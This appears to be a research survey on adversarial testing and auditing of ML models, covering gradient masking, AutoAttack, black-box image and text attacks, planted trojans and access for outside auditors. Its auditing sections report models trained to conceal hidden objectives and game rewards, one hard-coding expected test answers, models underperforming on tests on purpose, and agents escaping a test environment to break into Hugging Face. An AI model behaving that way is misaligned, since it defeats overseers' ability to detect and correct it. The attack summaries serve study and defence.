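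A calculation shows why the analogy with code fails. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each is active on a random half of all images. After ten images, the expected number of neurons that have never been active is $1000/2^{10}$, or about one. Coverage is then about 99.9%, whatever the images show and whether or not the model labels them correctly. But there are $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a network's mistakes usually depend on the combination. An adversarially altered image of a lighthouse could activate much the same neurons as the original and still get a different label.

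Researchers have proposed finer coverage measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron takes in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts values outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a measure based on pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Work on such measures continues in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025). Full coverage is harder to reach on these measures than on the original, but they still cover a tiny part of the possible combinations, and none accounts for whether the model's answer is right.

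### From an attack to a bug

The word "nobody" led to a description of a bug because other words of the same kind caused the same failure. That suggests three constraints on a gradient search. The same change should work on many inputs, which filters out failures specific to one text or photograph. The change should consist of parts that people can name, such as words or objects. And the failure should recur when the tester replaces those parts with others of the same kind, chosen without gradients.

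"Zoning tapping fiennes" meets the first two constraints but not the third, because nobody knows what kind of phrase it is. Transferring to other models doesn't make up for failing the third constraint. More than half of the ordinary pixel attacks in Nakkiran's experiment fooled a new classifier, but they had no description that a person could use.

The third constraint is a black-box test, so it runs into the oracle problem again, because someone has to check that "sad people are outside" should still get the same answer as "people are outside". The gradient helps choose which words or objects to try, but it may add little when a tester already has a good guess, as with word counts in SNLI.

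## Experiments that attack the same model with and without gradients

Several studies have attacked the same models both with and without gradients. Someone who has a model's weights can also query it, so white-box access can never be a disadvantage. Yet attacks that use only outputs sometimes find more failures than gradient attacks on the same model, which means something has gone wrong with the gradient attack.

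### Gradients that mislead

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which small changes that fool the model exist but its gradients do not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits each original paper had set on changes to the input.

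"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways in which a defence can mask gradients. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so changing a pixel from one to the other doesn't affect the output, and the gradient is zero. Other defences add randomness, which makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. A third group puts the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

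An attacker can overcome each of these and still use gradients. Against rounding, the attacker runs the model as usual but computes the gradient as though rounding left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Against a long chain, the attacker searches over a different set of variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 10% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. The defences can't be ranked by these figures because the data sets and limits differed.

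The paper also lists warning signs for testers. One is that a single gradient step works better than many small ones. Another is that random sampling finds failures where a gradient attack finds none. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, when it could replace the image altogether. Finally, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the tester should suspect a flaw in the white-box attack before trusting the model.

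A model can also mask its gradients by accident. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. With the usual loss, the gradient for an image with correct label $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_i-z_y\big)$$

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 1 and every other label 0, each term in the gradient is zero. For example, a model with two labels and raw scores of 2 and 0 gives the correct label a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which label wins on any input, but it reduces the wrong label's probability here to about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, although the model is exactly as easy to fool as before.

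Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence. The model classified 81.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and a gradient attack using the standard loss left that almost unchanged, at 79.7%. They replaced the loss with

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest raw scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this fraction the same. An attack on the same model with a version of this loss left only 41.2% of the images correctly classified. Both attacks had full access to the weights, so the whole difference came from the choice of loss.

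### A search that ignores gradients

Testers can detect gradient masking by running an attack that doesn't use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known one, designed for testers who can see a model's scores. The attack starts by adding vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it up or down by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the others. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

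The attack fooled an ordinary ImageNet classifier on every image the model had classified correctly, with changes limited to 5% of the brightness range and at most 10,000 queries per image. It took 73 queries on average, and half the images needed 11 or fewer. The stripes alone fooled another network more than half the time, so the median there was one query.

Much of this efficiency comes from the shape of the change. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels but scattered them at random, with independent signs, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401. Image networks of this type process small square patches of neighbouring pixels, so a uniform square affects them strongly. The attacker is therefore using some knowledge of how such networks are built, even without a gradient.

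Square also works where gradient masking weakens gradient-based attacks. The researchers took a digit classifier trained to resist one kind of change and attacked it with another kind, limited to a Euclidean length of 2.5. Projected gradient descent left 69.2% of digits correctly classified when run from one starting point and 36.0% when run from 100, while Square left 2.4%.

Other black-box attacks did much worse on the same digits. *Prior Convictions* uses an attack that estimates gradients from scores. It left accuracy at 32.4%, little better than an attack using the true gradient with 100 starts, because the gradient it was estimating was itself misleading. Another attack left accuracy at 94.9% because it tried only the extreme points of a small box inside the permitted region. A black-box attack therefore avoids the effects of masking only if its search doesn't rely on gradients, including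 estimated ones, and it can still fail for other reasons.

Gradient attacks can sometimes overcome gradient masking with enough compute. On one defended digit classifier, a single run of a gradient attack reduced accuracy to 62.4%, while 10,000 runs from different starting points reduced it to 4.1%. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 6.1% in one run of up to 20,000 queries.

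### AutoAttack

Each kind of search misses some failures that others find, so Croce and Hein combined several in AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers. It runs three gradient attacks and Square, which gets 5,000 queries per image. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss and the other uses a version of the new loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

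Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Most of the original evaluations had also used gradient attacks, so those researchers had overrated their defences despite having full access to the models.

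The next table shows the share of test images that six of the models still classified correctly. The first three rows are defences by other teams, named after their lead authors, and the rest are adversarially trained networks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels out of 255 for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, 30% of the full range for digits, and 4 levels for ImageNet.

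| Model | No attack | Best of three gradient attacks | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.5% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarially trained, digits | 98.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

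Testing with gradients alone would have overestimated the robustness of Xiao's model by about 14 points. Chan's model would have seemed fairly robust under Square alone, but gradient attacks fooled it on nearly every image. Even on Xiao's model, gradient attacks succeeded where Square failed on about 2% of the images.

Square did best on all nine digit models, but on the ImageNet network, which classifies photographs, accuracy was 19 percentage points higher under Square than under the best gradient attack. Combining all four attacks added only one failure in 1,000 images. For photographs, Square is therefore mainly useful for checking whether the gradients can be trusted. If they can, it finds few failures that gradient attacks miss.

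### Black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models

Most black-box research has used undefended models and fairly large changes. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether the attacks still work under stricter conditions. It limited changes to 4 levels out of 255 and ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, first against an ordinary ResNet-50 and then against an adversarially trained one.

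All but two of the attacks fooled the ordinary network more than 40% of the time. The strongest, a transfer attack called LGV, succeeded 90.1% of the time. Against the adversarially trained network, every attack succeeded less than 17% of the time, and LGV's rate fell to 2.9%. Giving two of the attacks four times as many queries still left their success rates far below those against the ordinary network.

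AutoAttack still succeeded on the defended network 43.8% of the time, with the same limit on changes. Djilani and colleagues ran this comparison on nine defended models. The table shows four of them, with one attack for each level of access. SignFlip uses only the model's labels, and LGV sends no queries while preparing its images.

| Defended model | AutoAttack (weights) | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels) | LGV (surrogate only) |
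|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

On every model, attacks succeeded less often with each reduction in access. An attacker with the weights succeeded 2.5 to 3 times as often as one with only scores, and 10 to 16 times as often as one with only labels. These ratios are the most direct estimate available here of how much the weights help an attacker against a well-defended photograph classifier. They depend on the particular attacks used, though, and a better label-only attack would narrow the gap.

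The results in the last column also depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. These tests used ordinary networks as surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained ones, success against defended targets rose by an average of about 6 percentage points. Against Swin-L, the success rate of BASES, an attack that uses queries to set the weight of each of several surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. That is higher than Square's rate and about half of AutoAttack's. Against an undefended target, the same switch lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points.

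Robust models make better surrogates when the target is also robust, which helps settle the disagreement over whether they make better surrogates in general. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the networks had very different designs.

The white-box ranking of defences mostly held for black-box attacks, but the model ranked second against AutoAttack was an exception. It combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Seven transfer and hybrid attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older, lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes it vulnerable to attacks computed on ordinary surrogates. A developer who relied on the AutoAttack ranking would choose this model over others that better resist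 the attacks outsiders are most likely to use.

### How test conditions change the result

A black-box attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the attack could change the input and how many queries it could make. BlackboxBench, the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, covers 14,950 combinations of attack, model, data set and goal. When each pixel value could change by at most one level out of 255, no score-based attack succeeded more than 31% of the time. When the limit was 32 levels, one succeeded 79% of the time and the rest succeeded every time. Nearly every attack will therefore succeed in a study that tests only large changes to undefended models.

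Some images also resist every query-based attack or require thousands of queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted the regions around these images and found that the images lie far from the decision boundary. They also traced the paths that projected gradient descent and an attack with estimated gradients took from the same images. Projected gradient descent used the true gradient to make precise corrections near the boundary, while the other attack followed a smoother but less accurate path. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of a few images.

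The benchmark also covers defences that target an attacker's queries. Adding random noise to each query mainly slows attacks and prevents few of them. A method called AAA alters the model's output scores to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction. It reduced the success of these attacks considerably while leaving accuracy on ordinary images intact. This is the black-box counterpart of gradient masking, because the underlying classifier is no more robust and an attacker with the weights could bypass the altered scores. A tester who uses only scores can therefore overestimate a model's robustness as badly as one who uses only gradients.

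Suya and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are unfair because the attacks had access to different information. For example, a 2020 paper compared its new attack, which used four surrogate models, with Square, which used none. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average and Square needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square the same four surrogates by first trying adversarial images computed on them and running Square only on the images that failed. Square's average fell to 117 queries, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for the new attack.

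More information doesn't guarantee a better attack, either. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels, but Suya and colleagues found just one earlier attack designed for that case. They adapted Square to use only the top label's score, and it easily beat the earlier attack. But SignFlip, which uses no scores, mostly did better than the adapted Square. Within 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while the best full-score attack almost always succeeded. Full scores help so much that there must be a better way to use the top label's score.

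Comparisons of transfer attacks can mislead because researchers usually run each attack for the same number of steps, often 10 or 40, even though a step of one attack can take twice as long as a step of another. When Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, some rankings reversed. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough time. An attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the altered images fool the surrogate almost immediately, long before success on the target levels off. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined.

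### Swapping words with and without gradients

The corresponding experiments on text start from TextFooler, a query-only attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The attack deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's score changes, then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. Automatic filters check that each replacement is the same part of speech as the original word and that the text keeps a similar meaning.

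Without access to gradients, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews. It changed about 6% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review on average.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) developed a white-box alternative in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their attack gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of appearing at each position, so it can search over continuous numbers, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to rank individual swaps. Gradient steps adjust the probabilities to fool the model, while extra terms in the loss favour fluent text with a meaning close to the original. The attacker then samples sentences from the adjusted probabilities.

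The paper reports stronger results than earlier attacks on several language tasks. The researchers also sampled adversarial sentences using one model's gradients and tried them on other models until one worked, which required only the other models' labels. This matched or beat existing query attacks, so gradients help with text too. However, TextFooler chooses from a list of near-synonyms, while the gradient attack can in principle choose any word, so a difference in their success rates reflects both the use of gradients and the wider choice of words.

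*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed how much an attack's success rate depends on which changes are permitted. The researchers asked people to judge the output of TextFooler and another synonym attack. The altered texts often differed in meaning from the originals, and 38% contained new grammatical errors. Many of the recorded successes were therefore not adversarial examples, because the correct answer may have changed too. When the researchers tightened the filters to match people's judgements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

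That drop is larger than the most gradients could have added to the film-review result, which was 13.6 points, because TextFooler had already cut BERT's accuracy to 13.6%. For text classifiers of that period, the rules for acceptable rewordings affected measured robustness far more than access to the weights did. HotFlip's strict rules on whole-word swaps had a similar effect.

### Why images and language differ

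Gradients help most when there are many possible changes and each one is small, as with the pixel values of a photograph. A review of 200 words with five acceptable synonyms for each has only 1,000 single-word changes, so a tester can try them all and measure each effect exactly instead of using the gradient's rough estimate. Stricter rules about preserving meaning shorten the list further, which reduces both the number of failures and the advantage of having the weights.

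When an attack on images tightly limits pixel changes, a person doesn't need to check each result. No comparable limit exists for sentences, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning. Unless its loss includes a good measure of meaning, a gradient attack on text tries many changes that a reader would reject. Morris and colleagues found that the automatic filters in use were too lenient.

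*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current gradient attacks on large language models are still unreliable. If a developer tests a language model only with gradient attacks and they fail, that is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed AutoAttack run on an image classifier.

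## Experiments with planted faults, and how much access auditors need

A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Similarly, an ordinary bug hunt doesn't show how many bugs it missed. Someone who finds twelve bugs in a model doesn't know whether it has thirteen or a thousand.

Researchers can measure what a method misses by planting a fault and seeing whether testers find it. Suppose the hotel chain's developers secretly train their sentiment classifier to label every review that mentions a balcony "positive". They ask ten testers to work out what is wrong with it, and three succeed. The estimated detection rate for this fault is 30%, but with only ten testers the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The developers know which fault they planted, so they can tell whether a tester's answer is right. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental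 ones.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* planted twelve trojans, four of each of three kinds, in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. A trojan is a link between a trigger in the input and a wrong answer. The researchers created the trojans by retraining the network on data that included some deliberately mislabelled pictures.

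| Kind of trigger | Pictures changed in training | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pasted picture | 1 in 3,000 | Smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Texture of the whole image | 1 in 3,000 | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | 1 in 1,500 (label only) | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and a tester could not infer from that drop that smileys or forks cause errors. A behavioural test could still expose some of the trojans, but the tester would first have to think of trying forks, which is the hard part. If 31% of pictures containing a fork get the label "cicada", a tester who tries ten such pictures has about a 97% chance of seeing the error at least once.

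The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Even when the picture already contained a pasted trigger, most of these tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Nine other tools used the network's internals to build pictures that push the network towards a chosen label. These included feature-level attacks and SNAFUE, which automates copy/paste attacks.

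To test whether these pictures helped people identify the triggers, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people. Nine groups of 100 each saw the pictures from one tool, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. For every trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the best tools. People who saw all nine sets of pictures did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. No tool worked for the texture triggers.

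These results came under favourable conditions. The tools had the model's weights and targeted the label that each trojan produced, and people chose from a short list of answers. A real auditor would have 1,000 possible labels to consider and no list of answers. The researchers also note that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so accidental faults may be harder to find. A later contest on the same task produced a new record, but Casper, Yun and colleagues report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains difficult. The benchmark shows that having the weights does not guarantee success, but it does not show how much they help, because none of the nine picture-building tools worked from outputs alone.

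### Hidden behaviour in language models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others varied the auditors' access. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to identify the hidden objective, and three succeeded, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that could only send queries failed.

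That is weak evidence about how much access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed, it would be the query-only team a quarter of the time. The comparison also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because it varied both together.

Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, to repeat the audit many times. They took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users or arguing against the regulation of AI. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on example conversations or on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained each copy not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

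The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Outputs | 53.2% |
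| Automated prefilling | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Internals | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without presenting it as a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. When the agent operated these tools by itself, they did no better than ordinary chat. They became useful once a second language model wrote many varied prompts and passed all the results to the agent.

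Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's internal activity that is meant to make its answers more honest. It often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Four other tools also used the model's internals, including the sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into features that people can name, and the activation oracle, a model trained to describe that activity in words. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

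The best output-only tools probably worked by making the models reproduce parts of their training data. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, but in only about 31% of audits of models trained on conversations, a figure inferred from its overall rate. User sampling, which makes a model write users' messages, exposed a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how it treated people from other companies. User sampling led to the behaviour being found in 29 of 32 audits of models with the weaker concealment training, while none of the internal tools helped.

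Clues about the training data therefore seem to have helped more than readings of internal activity. This fits the result of the 2025 game, but a direct test would give the data to one group of auditors and the weights to another, and neither experiment did that.

AuditBench also does not show how useful gradients are, because none of its tools used them to search for inputs. Most of the internal tools examined each model on the same 50 general prompts, while the automated output tools used varied prompts, which the agent could direct. The agent also missed good evidence. One model had learned to write code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer current, and a stronger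 one might have used the clue.

### How the planting affects the result

Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways, which changes how well auditing tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small language models from an earlier project, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision such as whether to buy a car. That training had also taught them to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason. An auditor who relied on questions would fail on that model, but only because of a side effect of the planting.

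Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, which restored much of the lost ability. They then tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished prediction from one of its middle layers. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage from planting rules can make tools that use a model's internals less effective, as well as those that use its outputs.

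A comparison based on one way of planting faults is therefore hard to generalise. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, and no tool beat ordinary chat on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If accidental faults in commercial models resemble that group, auditors have no good tool of either kind.

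### When more queries can replace internals

For some small models, access to the weights adds nothing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage, using simulated patient data in which they had planted relationships, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool for running calculations, with access to either a network's weights or only its predictions. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 with predictions alone.

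Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed some deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated their risk. Astra identified this group in all three runs at each level of access. A short program that used only predictions found nearly the same group in under a second, though they wrote it knowing what kind of group to look for.

These networks had at most 20 inputs. Finite differences can estimate the full gradient of such a network in 40 queries, a tiny fraction of the number needed for a photograph. The result is therefore weak evidence about image classifiers or chatbots, which have far more possible inputs.

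Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together, and found that the best mix depends on the question. In one task, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people. With a reasonably large auditing model, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity is an average of outputs.

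A second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only predicted labels did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. Access to either scores or internal activity helped.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models instructed to deceive. A detector's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector trained on 3,000 replies without the model's internal activity scored 0.90, and one trained on 100 replies with activity from a single late layer scored 0.92. Adding more layers improved the score by almost nothing for most of the models. Detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds.

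### Is black-box access insufficient?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors who need a high level of scrutiny should have access to the model's weights, as well as "outside-the-box" access to its training data, code and documentation. The planted-fault experiments support some parts of their case better than others.

They first point out that there are so many possible inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. The image trojans illustrate this problem, since few people would think of giving a photograph the texture of elephant skin. This is a reason to want a better search method, but having the weights did not provide one for texture triggers.

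Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers without fixing the model. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted responses strongly supports this, though it used very small classifiers. Auditors who cannot trust that the outputs come from the right computation need to see some of the computation.

Another argument for white-box access is that gradient attacks are stronger, and that many black-box attacks only approximate them. This held for the photograph classifiers that Djilani and colleagues attacked, but it is less convincing for language models, on which gradient attacks are still unreliable. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but they reply that gradient attacks find different failures, such as nonsense strings that no person would try. That is a good reason to use both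 if the auditor cares about worst cases.

They also argue that internals can supply evidence that a fault is absent, which no finite number of queries can do. For example, if no classifier could tell from a chatbot's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot could hardly be pandering to the user's political views. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely rule out pandering, because almost any capable chatbot will represent what a user has just said about their politics. Finding that information inside the model would not show that it affects the answers either. The lie detectors also did poorly on new kinds of lie, so a detector that finds nothing may simply have learned the wrong pattern.

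White-box access also lets auditors retrain a model to see whether it has abilities that don't show in its ordinary answers. None of the experiments described here tested this directly, but Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

The language-model experiments support the argument for access to training data more than the other arguments for access, but only indirectly. Casper and colleagues point out that data and documentation help auditors choose what to test and trace a fault to its source. In AuditBench, the agent did best with tools that recovered some of this information through the models' outputs. A developer could save auditors that work by showing them the data.

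On this evidence, queries are enough for some audits and useless for others. Casper and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that every audit should state what access the auditors had, applies to both. This is because "We found no hidden behaviour" means something different from a team with a week of chat access than from one with the weights and training data.

### The case for limiting access

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the product and can remove its safeguards. Training data can also contain trade secrets and personal information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, partly because it carries fewer of these risks. It adds that black-box methods work on any kind of model and that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system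 behaves in practice.

That guarantee holds only if the auditor's queries are handled like everyone else's. A developer could substitute responses, and a model could behave differently when it detects a test. Black-box access also carries security risks. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train copies of commercial models.

Deeper access also takes more time and work. Charnock and colleagues expect outside evaluators to need more than 20 working days for experimental white-box methods. In AuditBench, the raw readings of internal activity were too long and noisy for the agent to use, so the researchers first had to develop several stages of filtering. Auditors with a fixed budget might find more by putting the same effort into better prompts.

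But auditors can use a model's internals without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results. The auditors could first develop these analyses on a mock model. Those who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They would follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that employees already pose.

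The technical version needs careful design, because some combinations of internal readings would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. In the lie-detection results, one late layer provided most of the benefit, which suggests that a developer could supply only that layer's activity, averaged over each reply, and keep the rest private. But for Mistral, one of the four language models, deeper layers kept providing more information, so a rule based on the other three would give Mistral's auditors too little access.

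### What outside auditors had by late 2026

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to the internals, training data and source code of leading models as highly limited. Charnock and colleagues wrote that month that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model. They proposed three levels of access, with white-box access in the most experimental level, and considered the middle level feasible for developers.

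Outside investigators can get little access even after a serious incident. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

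Some developers have since moved towards embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within the company. Goyal and colleagues cite as an example a partnership between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September. They note a trade-off between having a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and having a larger number of auditors who are more independent but have less access.

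In December, six signatories of a voluntary accord with the White House accepted a deadline for hiring outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline is 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by independent board members by the same day.

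Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the listed commitments specifies what access the auditors will get, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it no more access than a paying customer has.

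## Trials on commercial products

Researchers who test a product without its maker's help have the same access as a paying customer. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, sent hand-written sentences to commercial sentiment services. Other researchers have looked for worst-case inputs, either by computing attacks on public surrogate models or by using the product's own answers to guide the search.

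These trials cover different amounts of the product. A test that records the speed limit shown on a car's dashboard covers the camera, the sign-reading model and the display software, because the reading depends on all three. A program that sends text to a model through a paid interface tests little besides the model. An attack can succeed on a model and fail on the product around it, and some attacks that look weak on a model work better on the product.

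### Printed signs and real cars

Many new cars use a front camera to read traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sign reader of one production car on a test track in Israel. The researchers used their own classifiers to compute about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, each meant to be misread as a different limit. They showed these on a television, photographed them from many angles, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the usable photographs. They then chose a smaller set by hand, printed those signs at full size and drove the car past them.

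About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so an unselected sign would probably do much worse. Some signs also froze the sign reader for about a minute, which nobody had designed them to do. The researchers could not find the cause because they saw only the system's final output. A study of the sign-reading model alone would probably have missed the freeze.

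In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one reads both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car produced which result.

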